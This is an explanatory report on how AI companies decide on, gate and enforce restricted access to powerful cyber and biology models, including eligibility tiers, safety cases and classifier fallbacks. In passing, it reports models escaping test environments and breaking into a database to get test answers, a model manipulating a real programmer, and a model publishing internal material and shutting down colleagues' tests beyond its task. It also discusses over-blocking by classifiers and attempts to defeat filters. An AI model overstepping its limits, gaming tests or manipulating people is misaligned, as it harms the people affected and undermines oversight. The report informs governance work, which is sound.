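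OpenAI planned a split release for Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It would offer the model broadly but at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. This avoids withholding the whole model from most customers, but it works only if users can't get around the block on the general version.

### The evidence on Mythos Preview

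Anthropic's case for withholding Mythos Preview rested mainly on the model's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, known as exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, already publicly available, was good at finding flaws but rarely managed to exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two direct comparisons Anthropic made between the models.

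| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox 147 browser | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181, plus 29 cases of partial control |
| Less severe crashes in open-source software (lowest two of five levels) | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Complete takeover of a program (highest level) | 0 | 10 |

The crash tests covered about 7,000 points of entry into roughly 1,000 open-source projects. They provide stronger evidence than the Firefox test, which used flaws that had already been fixed, because all ten programs that Mythos Preview took over were fully up to date. Anthropic also repeated the Firefox test without the two flaws behind most of the successes, and Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, and not reliably.

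The model also made attacks easier for people with little expertise or money. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. A thousand runs against the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen flaws besides the most serious one.

A later paper, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), explains that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to combine such steps into a complete attack. At the time of the announcement, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. If Anthropic had released the model generally, attackers could have used it to find the unrepaired ones.

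Anthropic's safeguards were not ready for the general public either. Anthropic monitors partners for clearly prohibited work, such as making computer worms, and for riskier dual-use work, such as writing exploits. But it does not block flagged requests, because defenders need to use some of the same methods as attackers. For future general releases of models with strong cyber capabilities, it plans to block prohibited uses and, in most cases, high-risk dual-use requests. With Mythos Preview, it had to rely on its choice of partners to prevent much of the misuse that blocking would prevent in a public product.

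Restricted access could only give defenders time to start repairing important software before comparable models became widely available, and that was its purpose. When Anthropic made its announcement, OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small set of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, but they acknowledge that attackers could gain the advantage first if developers release such models carelessly.

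Most of this evidence came from Anthropic. However, *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, reports that the AI Security Institute confirmed the model could carry out multi-stage attacks. This supports Anthropic's claim about the danger, but it does not show that Anthropic chose the right number of partners.

### Who makes the decision

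The four companies' published policies divide responsibility differently.

| Company | Who reviews the evidence | Who makes the final decision | Board's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (2025 framework) | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards | Executive officers or their delegates | General oversight |
| OpenAI (2025 framework) | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | A committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision |
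| Anthropic (2026 system card) | Subject experts, with feedback from other staff | The Responsible Scaling Officer, on the level of catastrophic risk | Under the policy before 2026, the board saw deployment decisions before they took effect |
| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | Internal safety councils | A corporate governance body, with no individual named | Not set out |

At OpenAI, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on whether the safeguards work. According to OpenAI's 2025 update to its framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews both, judges the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on whether to deploy. The leaders can reject this advice, and Microsoft's executives can likewise reject a recommendation. Google's written rule is stricter, although the governance body that applies it is made up of Google employees. If a model has reached a threshold,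 Google may put it on general release only after that body finds the safety argument adequate.

A board's power to reverse a decision is useful only if it learns of the decision in time. Anthropic's account of the decision to withhold Mythos Preview does not name the person who made it. Because that decision fell outside the company's scaling policy, the policy does not show who could have overruled it.

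Companies also decide how to offer models they did not build. In August 2025 Microsoft gave customers of its Azure cloud service a limited preview of xAI's Grok 4 instead of a full launch, according to *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Model* (Harikrishnan A, 2025).

### OpenAI's staged reviews and safety cases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containing the model in an isolated environment. When staff begin to use it, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. For outside customers, the company adds protections against large-scale misuse.

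The early reviews matter because staff use can give a model far more freedom than research does. Employees may connect it to the internet, their workplace messages and the company's code, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A single review before public release would come too late to prevent harm during staff use.

The reviews draw on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Aviation and nuclear power companies already use them. Under an ordinary test plan, a company may go ahead because nobody found a serious problem, but a safety case requires it to explain why finding no problem in the tests is good evidence of safety.

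The evaluation group Apollo Research is assessing four claims about OpenAI's models, listed by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not reward the models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims in a safety case depend on one another. For example, if a model can hide its reasoning, the fact that no attempts were observed during internal use is much weaker evidence. A good safety case states these dependencies so that a reviewer can see how much of the argument fails if one piece of evidence turns out to be wrong.

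In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its safety cases are not yet as rigorous as those in older industries. It calls them an "aspirational north star" and explains that each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Engineers can often calculate when a metal part will fail, but nobody has a comparable method for a new model. For now, a safety case mainly helps reviewers find gaps in the evidence.

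### What outside evaluators need

Outside evaluators can correct for a company's interest in a favourable result, but only if the company gives them background information and access to the model, preferably including a version without safeguards. OpenAI has agreed to give its assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including earlier versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

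Time matters just as much. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had given testers less than a week to check an upcoming model, whereas Apollo's team of six is due to spend four months inside the company. Anthropic reports that one outside evaluation of Mythos Preview's research skills gave the model too little time to run many experiments, so the results probably understate its ability. A company that allows only a short test should not be reassured by a poor score.

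Evaluators have no general right to this access. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the AI Security Institute. This was the first time the Institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times. Similar US organisations got access.

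A few weeks earlier, in late July, the Institute ran 122 tests of seven models on simulated company networks and recorded 19 unauthorised actions in ten of them. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the previous version, Mythos 5, tried to manipulate a real programmer outside the simulation while running without safety filters. Nothing published shows that this led Anthropic to leave the Institute out. Still, Mythos 5.1 also had relaxed safeguards, so a test by the same team would have been particularly useful.

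In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argues that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. The article also notes that one exclusion does not necessarily indicate a policy, since the Institute had tested Mythos Preview in April and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra days before the report.

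### When internal sign-off fails

Microsoft and OpenAI set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), the board reviewed the most capable models before their first release or before either company built them into products. In 2024 a former OpenAI researcher alleged that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval.

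Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first told The New York Times that the company's tests in India had not involved GPT-4. After an investigation by The New Yorker, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine there, according to the Indian newspaper Madhyamam. In that account, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. OpenAI's lead counsel has rejected the allegations. Microsoft's confirmation establishes that the test took place, but the claims about OpenAI's advice and the board meeting still depend on the investigation.

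Microsoft also missed warnings from users. Fortune (2023) reported that people in India appear to have encountered the company's chatbot months before its public launch in February 2023, when its hostile and erratic replies made headlines. A Microsoft executive wrote at the time that nobody had complained during a year of tests in several markets. Semafor reported that he later acknowledged his team had missed some cases.

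A review board cannot stop a test that nobody submits to it. One technical remedy is for the engineers who control the servers to require a recorded approval before they connect any new model to outside users, even for a small trial. The company should also treat such a trial as a release, because participants face the same risks as later customers.

Sign-off can also fail because the launch date leaves too little time for testing. In 2024 OpenAI expected a tight schedule for testing GPT-4o. According to the Sun Journal, a company representative said its leaders had agreed to launch an earlier version, which staff had already tested, if the results were alarming. This precaution is sensible because it lets executives reject a model without cancelling the launch, but staff still need enough time to find problems.

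In a 24-hour review before Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally, a team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, found no evidence of consistent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic later acknowledged that the review had missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only during weeks of monitored use. In one case, an early version published internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. In another, a researcher asked it to stop one test, and it shut down similar tests that colleagues were running, despite warnings to be careful.

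Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. The worst behaviour was rare and tended to occur in long sessions, which are hard to reproduce in a day. Anthropic plans to repeat the check for future models, with rehearsals and more tests in the tools that staff use.

### Keeping a model inside the company

A company that decides against releasing a model may still use it heavily itself. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used for coding, longer independent tasks and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release it and described it as one of many exploratory versions.

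Internal use can also harm people outside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models without their usual safeguards, including one it had not released, had escaped from a test environment. They broke into a database at the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* also warns that an employee could misuse a version without safeguards, a thief could steal it, or the model could subtly corrupt the research used to build its successors.

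By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest models at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how widely their colleagues share these views.

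OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It had already delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

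Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that some insiders favour a compromise in which companies keep the full models in-house and sell narrower products for business, science or mathematics. Customers would get some of the benefits, and the companies could block more of the dangerous uses. But their staff would still work with the full models, and a few companies would have private use of the most capable systems.

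Keeping a model in-house also reduces outside scrutiny. California's requirement to publish a report on each new model applies only when a third party gets access, so the public may learn little about a model that a company uses every day. The company should still assess the model, limit which employees and systems it can reach, and be able to stop it quickly. OpenAI has built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also introduced stricter controls after the Hugging Face break-in. In September, however, another research model got past its network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

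## Setting eligibility rules and checking applicants

A company that restricts access has to write eligibility rules and check applicants against them. These checks need to keep out attackers without denying hospitals, small firms and independent researchers tools that could protect them.

### What to restrict, and on what proof

A company can restrict a capability by person, organisation, use or feature, and most schemes combine several of these.

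Checking a person's passport confirms their identity and makes a ban harder to evade, but it doesn't show what they intend to do. An organisation is easier to look up and hold to a contract, but approving one may give access to dozens of employees whom the AI company has never checked. Approving a specific use addresses harm most directly, because the same face-matching software can unlock an office door or track protesters. However, a customer approved to use it for doors could still use it to track protesters.

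Restricting a single feature affects the fewest people. Anthropic did this in September 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, but its safeguards redirect requests for working exploits to the company's Opus models. Only vetted users get Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

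The company also has to decide how much of what applicants say to accept without checking. An attestation is an applicant's formal statement that, for instance, its staff have passed background checks. Attestations are easy to collect, and a false one gives the company grounds to end the contract. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an application form with contract terms attached, treats false or misleading information as a material breach. OpenAI also requires most organisations in its cybersecurity programme to cover, without a cap, whatever OpenAI owes third parties if they misuse their access. An established company has much more to lose by signing such terms dishonestly than a criminal with a newly registered shell company.

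Evidence is something the AI company can check for itself, such as an entry in a business register. Requiring it stops more impostors, but takes reviewers' time and favours applicants who already have certificates and a public record.

Payment is a poor substitute for either. An attacker who needs 30 accounts to wear down a filter, as in the earlier example, would pay only $600 a month at $20 per subscription. OpenAI tells customers that a purchase or contract does not guarantee a place in its cybersecurity programme.

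Published criteria let honest applicants prepare and let outsiders check whether the company treats similar applicants alike. They also show fraudsters which documents to forge. A company that keeps some discretion can refuse an applicant who has the required documents but whose explanation makes no sense. It can also favour a big customer over a small one, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

### Three schemes compared

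Microsoft's Limited Access policy has covered face identification and several other services since June 2022. OpenAI started its programme for security work in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) and now calls it Daybreak. Anthropic's scheme, set out in *Cyber Verification Program*, had one level of access until October 2026 and now has three.

| | Microsoft Limited Access, July 2025 | OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber (Daybreak), November 2026 | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program, December 2026 |
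|---|---|---|---|
| What is restricted | Face identification, advanced voice cloning, celebrity recognition and other features | Models that refuse fewer security requests, and specialised cyber models | Models with looser cyber safeguards |
| Who can get access | Customers with a Microsoft account team | Individuals in the lower tier; organisations in both | Individuals in the lowest tier; organisations in all three |
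| Main checks | Registration form, work email address, choice of a listed use | Identity check for individuals; stronger verification for the upper tier | Photo ID or business registration; proof of experience or authority in the upper tiers |
| Permitted use | Only the use chosen at registration | Security work on systems the user owns or has permission to test | Security work within the tier; separate approval for serving clients |
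| Basis for decisions | Customer status and a fixed list of uses, then a review | Identity, risk, purpose and ability to strengthen cybersecurity generally | Published evidence for each tier, with no guarantee of approval |
| Time to a reply | 5 to 10 business days, sometimes longer | No published target | Two days, two weeks or longer, depending on the tier |

Microsoft has the narrowest rule about who may be a customer. In July 2025 it accepted only "managed" customers, meaning those who work directly with its account teams, and took no requests to become one. Other companies could still submit the form in case Microsoft had an eligibility programme for them. The rule is practical because the account team knows the customer and can ask about the project. But having an account team mostly reflects a commercial relationship, so the rule could exclude a small clinic with a safe use and admit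 a large retailer with a riskier one.

Microsoft also requires customers to pick one use from the form for each service and forbids any other use. If a harmless use is missing from the form, the customer can only suggest it to Microsoft and wait. Microsoft does not explain in its policy how reviewers weigh an application that meets the basic conditions, so the reviewers have a lot of discretion.

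OpenAI divides access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking reported flaws. Red is for authorised attacks, including writing exploits, on systems that the customer owns or whose owners have consented. It comes with a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they must be at least 18, have a paid plan, secure their account with a hardware key and pass an identity check.

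On OpenAI's newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, only users in the Red tier get fewer refusals. An independent researcher who passes every check therefore faces the same safeguards on Astra as any other customer, and must use an older model for work that those safeguards block.

### Anthropic's three tiers

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, confirming and ranking flaws | Authorised break-in tests, imitating attackers, writing attack tools and exploits | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
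| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Evidence | Identity or business check and a description of the work | Business check and proof of the team's experience | Authority to test such systems and a list of work that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations; an individual's access covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
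| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand | None |
| US government's role | None stated | None stated | Works with Anthropic on the review of every application |

Anthropic asks for different proof from different applicants to the Red Team tier. A company's in-house team must show that the company runs a proper security programme, for example with a current ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty programme at least a year old. The team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and provide professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. A testing firm may need only one item in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws.

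Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operations and transfers between banks. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access. Anthropic does not say whether US officials can veto an applicant or only advise.

Some uses are off limits in every tier, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. The approval also does not remove the biology safeguards.

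Approval for a tier covers only internal use, which means work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug bounty research. An organisation that wants to serve clients has to apply again for each service or product. Anthropic accepts two kinds:

- A managed service, in which the organisation's staff use Claude and the client receives only finished work that they have reviewed.
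- A defensive product that clients can use without directing the model or seeing its raw output.

Anthropic does not yet accept products that let clients prompt the model themselves. This makes sense because one approved firm could otherwise pass the capability on to thousands of people nobody has checked. OpenAI has a similar rule against letting outside customers use Daybreak, though it allows approved users to test someone else's system with explicit permission.

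### Two applicants

Suppose an independent bug hunter looks for flaws in companies' websites and reports them for a reward. She has a Pro subscription, and Claude keeps blocking her when she tries to confirm a flaw.

She applies as an individual through Anthropic's online portal, so she can only request Defense Access. She shows her passport, may have to take a live selfie, and describes her work. She does not need a certificate or an employer. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and on her plan the access then turns on automatically. Her research counts as internal use because she chooses her own targets within the rules of public bounty programmes.

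Her difficulty comes after approval. Defense Access allows her to validate a flaw, but writing exploits requires the Red Team tier. A company may doubt that a flaw matters until she shows an attacker could use it, and the line between validating a flaw and building a small exploit is unclear. If Claude still blocks her, she can't move up as an individual, however good her record is.

She could register a company. If it then earned a CVE credit in its own name, it would have one of the proofs Anthropic accepts from testing firms. It would still need the right type of account and all the security controls for the tier, and Anthropic warns that the listed evidence does not guarantee approval.

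Now take a testing firm with six employees. Clients pay it to break into their networks and report how it got in. It has no accreditation and no CVE credit, so it needs all four of the alternative proofs:

1. A business registration at least a year old.
2. Public information about its testing services.
3. At least two testers with certificates in offensive security.
4. A redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

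The firm also attests that it has controls such as background checks, company-owned accounts and limits on outgoing network traffic. It should link to the certificate issuer's register where it can, because Anthropic usually rejects screenshots and LinkedIn profiles as proof.

The review is meant to take two weeks, but high demand has made the wait longer. If the firm already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that in the meantime. Even full Red Team approval doesn't cover client work, which is the firm's whole business. For that, it has to register its testing as a managed service, explain who operates the model and what clients receive, and have a company officer sign off, which takes about another week. If it starts a client's test before this approval, it breaks the terms and Anthropic can remove it from the programme.

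These rules seem reasonable for a firm with some history. They would exclude a firm that three experienced testers founded eight months ago, unless it had a CVE credit or an accreditation. Anthropic could fix this by accepting references for the founders' earlier work. The one-year rule delays an attacker who sets up a shell company, but it doesn't stop one who is willing to wait.

### Access to biology

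OpenAI runs two programmes for biologists. One lets vetted organisations use its ordinary models for biology research. Applicants must prove their identity, their link to the organisation and their authority to apply on its behalf. The research must also fit the organisation's mission, as virus research would for a vaccine developer. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion.

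The other programme covers GPT-Rosalind, a model OpenAI built for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI first offered it in April 2026 to selected companies and institutes, including Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI reserved access for organisations that work to improve human health, do legitimate research and have strong security and governance. In September, it opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide, as an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) explains.

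Organisations need a business agreement with OpenAI before they can request access to GPT-Rosalind, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that a subscription does not include access. Academic labs can apply through a separate route only if they are at US universities. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a scheme under which OpenAI pays for access for some developers of tools against future epidemics.

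Anthropic has moved more slowly. Its general Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development. In August 2026 it offered 10,000 free or discounted places to scientists in all fields, but biologists and chemists would still have to use the less capable Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. The company set up a Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government for these researchers. By early September it had enrolled the first participants but had not opened the programme to scientists in general.

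None of these programmes is aimed at biologists who work alone, whereas both companies let individual security researchers into their lower tiers. One reason could be that legitimate experiments with dangerous organisms usually take place in institutions, which have safety staff and laboratories that someone can inspect, while a skilled security researcher can find bugs with only a laptop. Biological misuse could also do more harm, so a company can justify turning away more honest applicants.

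### How strict should the checks be?

Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a restricted model and 100 of them mean harm. The company's checks stop 90% of the harmful applicants and reject 5% of the honest ones.

- Harmful applicants admitted: 100 × 10% = 10
- Honest applicants refused: 9,900 × 5% = 495

The checks reduce the share of harmful users from one in 100 applicants to about one in 940 approved users, but the company has also refused 585 people, 85% of whom are honest.

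Stricter checks stop more attackers, but they also refuse more honest people for each additional attacker stopped. The last column of the table shows this ratio, with both increases measured from the row above.

| Checks | Harmful applicants stopped | Honest applicants rejected | Harmful users admitted | Honest people refused | Extra honest refusals per extra attacker stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
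| None | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 | – |
| Light | 70% | 1% | 30 | 99 | 1.4 |
| Standard | 90% | 5% | 10 | 495 | 20 |
| Strict | 95% | 10% | 5 | 990 | 99 |
| Very strict | 99% | 20% | 1 | 1,980 | 248 |

Let *H* be the harm that one malicious user does and *B* the benefit lost when the company refuses one honest user. Moving to a stricter row is worthwhile if *H*/*B* exceeds the number in its last column. If a malicious user causes five break-ins a month and an honest one prevents 0.1, the ratio is 50. The company should then use the standard checks, because moving from standard to strict checks would prevent 25 break-ins a month but allow 49.5 that honest users would have prevented. If a malicious user of a biology model could cause a disaster thousands of times worse than the loss of one honest researcher's work, even the very strict checks are justified.

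Access tiers let a company apply different checks to capabilities with different ratios of benefit to risk. They also reduce how much an applicant loses when refused. A testing firm that is denied Red Team Access but keeps Defense Access misses out only on the capabilities that Red Team Access would have added.

The example treats all attackers alike, but real checks will catch an amateur with a forged passport much more often than a government-backed group that has run a convincing company for two years. The ten who get in are therefore probably more dangerous than the average attacker. The example also treats each applicant as one person, but a single Red Team approval can cover 75 people, and Anthropic relies on the firm's word that it has checked their backgrounds.

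Applicants can also try again, and Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who applied ten times would have a 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, chance of getting in. About 65 of the 100 attackers would then get in instead of ten. Honest applicants would benefit too, since a second attempt would cut the 495 wrongful refusals to about 25. In practice, attempts are not independent, because a reviewer who sees the same passport can look up the earlier application. A company should keep a record of refusals and ask for new evidence when someone reapplies.

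None of the three companies' programme guides gives a rejection rate or an error rate. A company could estimate how many honest applicants it refuses by having different reviewers re-examine a random sample of refusals. Attackers it approves are harder to count, since it learns only about the ones it later catches. It could hire testers to apply with fake companies and forged documents, although this tests the checks only against the tricks those testers think of.

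### Who gets left out

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite positions on how many defenders should have the strongest tools. OpenAI announced it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company argued that existing models could already help find flaws and that attackers were experimenting with AI, so safeguards could not wait until a model crossed a future threshold. It wanted to grant access by "clear, objective criteria" such as identity checks, and to automate the process over time. It did not think a company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves."

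Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) noted that Anthropic had just limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations because of the danger already described. In terms of the calculation above, Anthropic judged the potential harm from one malicious user to be very high. The limit also kept the group of users small enough for Anthropic to follow their work closely.

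The companies' arguments differed more than their practices. OpenAI's arguments were mainly about models with most safeguards in place. It released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions, first to vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. By December, Anthropic was admitting individuals to its lowest tier and OpenAI was reserving its upper tier for organisations, so the two schemes had become quite similar.

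OpenAI's stated principle is also hard to apply in practice, because an identity check is objective but reveals little about intent. Evidence that reveals more, such as years of published research, is harder to judge by a fixed rule and favours people who are already established. OpenAI's current factors include an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgement.

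Large companies got early access under both approaches. The 17 participants that OpenAI named in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) were mostly big banks and technology or security firms. In the same announcement, OpenAI committed $10 million in model credits, and the first recipients included specialist security firms such as Socket and Trail of Bits. Credits reduce a small team's costs, but the team still has to qualify for access.

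Some independent users complained that they couldn't find out how to apply. In May 2026 a writer for the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help explain a piece of malware that searched for Claude Code's own files. The safeguards blocked the request and referred the writer to the verification programme.

People who used Claude through another company's product had a harder time applying. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the support forum of the programming tool Cursor, one user wrote that Anthropic had told them to apply through Cursor, but that they could find no way to do so. In another thread, *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a user learned that only enterprise teams could apply through Cursor. These few cases don't show how common the problem was. Anthropic has since opened Defense Access to individuals, though users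 of other companies' products still need an enrolment link from the product's maker.

Applicants outside the United States face limits unrelated to their conduct. In mid-2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's main Mythos and Fable models, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers*. The government lifted the controls within weeks, and Anthropic prepared to restore worldwide access to its general model, as Turner reported in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science*. But when Mythos 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic offered it only to a set of US organisations while it worked with the government on admitting others. OpenAI's Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions.

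A company may have good reasons to accept applicants from its own country first, since it can check their documents more easily and courts can enforce its contracts with them. But software is used across borders, so if a volunteer in Brazil maintains a program that American hospitals use, excluding that volunteer leaves the hospitals less safe too. Testers at a European power grid who apply for Specialized Access have to accept a foreign government's role in reviewing an application about their own country's infrastructure.

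Applicants who think a company has wrongly refused them have little recourse. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. The company has good reason to keep some of those details secret, since they would help impostors. But its checks can go wrong. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual users, apologised and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

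A company could let rejected applicants appeal to a second reviewer without revealing how it detects fraud. It could also publish its refusal rates by country and by size of organisation. If it refused small foreign firms far more often than large American ones with similar evidence, it would then have to explain why.

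## Enforcing the restriction after access is granted

Once a company has approved an applicant, it has to keep unapproved users from accessing the restricted capability, mostly through technical controls. It also has to notice if the approved customer misuses the capability, which depends on how much of its customers' work it can see.

### One model at two levels of access

Since version 5, launched in June 2026, Anthropic has offered one model as both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company separated the two using classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check for potential misuse.

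1. A user sent a request to Fable 5.
2. The classifiers checked whether it concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looked like distillation (harvesting a model's answers to train a rival).
3. If no classifier flagged the request, Fable 5 answered it.
4. If one did, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice.

Anthropic gave approved users Mythos 5 with the safeguards lifted only in the area that matched their work. Security partners could use it without the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version with the cyber safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. Anthropic reported in the system card that Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers did not trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they did.

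This arrangement saves the company from training a second model, but the restriction is only as effective as the classifiers. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat them and found no universal method, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

Users need to know when a weaker model has answered, or they may trust the answer too much. Anthropic's launch announcement promised to notify users every time the system switched to a weaker model, although Jacobs, in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted*, describes the switch as silent. Anthropic did hide one restriction at first, on requests about developing advanced language models, which it estimated would affect 0.03% of traffic. It later made that restriction visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

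The same split applies to the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cyber requests now go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Developers who connect their own software to Fable have to set up this fallback themselves. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cyber programme through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs.

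### Wrongly blocked requests

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. The classifiers allow a request only if it looks clearly safe, so they miss fewer dangerous ones. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any of the company's earlier launches.

Anthropic at first blocked almost everything in biology, because useful and harmful work can look the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug. To develop it, scientists isolated the toxic parts of a snake venom.

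| Date | Version | What Anthropic has published about blocks |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | Blocks in fewer than 5% of sessions |
| July 2026 | Fable 5, new cyber classifier | More harmless coding requests blocked; no figure |
| August 2026 | Fable 5, new biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology blocks than at launch |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber blocks per session in Claude Code than on Fable 5 |
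| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than on Fable 5.1 (60% fewer in cyber, 40% in biology) |

Together, these figures suggest that cyber blocks fell to about 16% of their level before Fable 5.1 (0.4 × 0.4), and biology blocks to about 9% of their level at launch (0.15 × 0.6). Both estimates are rough because the figures cover different products and periods. Some of the fall in cyber blocks came from a rule change rather than better accuracy, because with version 5.1 Anthropic began to let Fable look for software flaws.

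The table doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million requests, it blocks 99 harmful and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of its blocks are wrong. If the company cuts the wrong blocks by 60%, about 98% of the remaining blocks are still wrong. Anthropic could publish a measured figure by having reviewers check a random sample of blocked requests.

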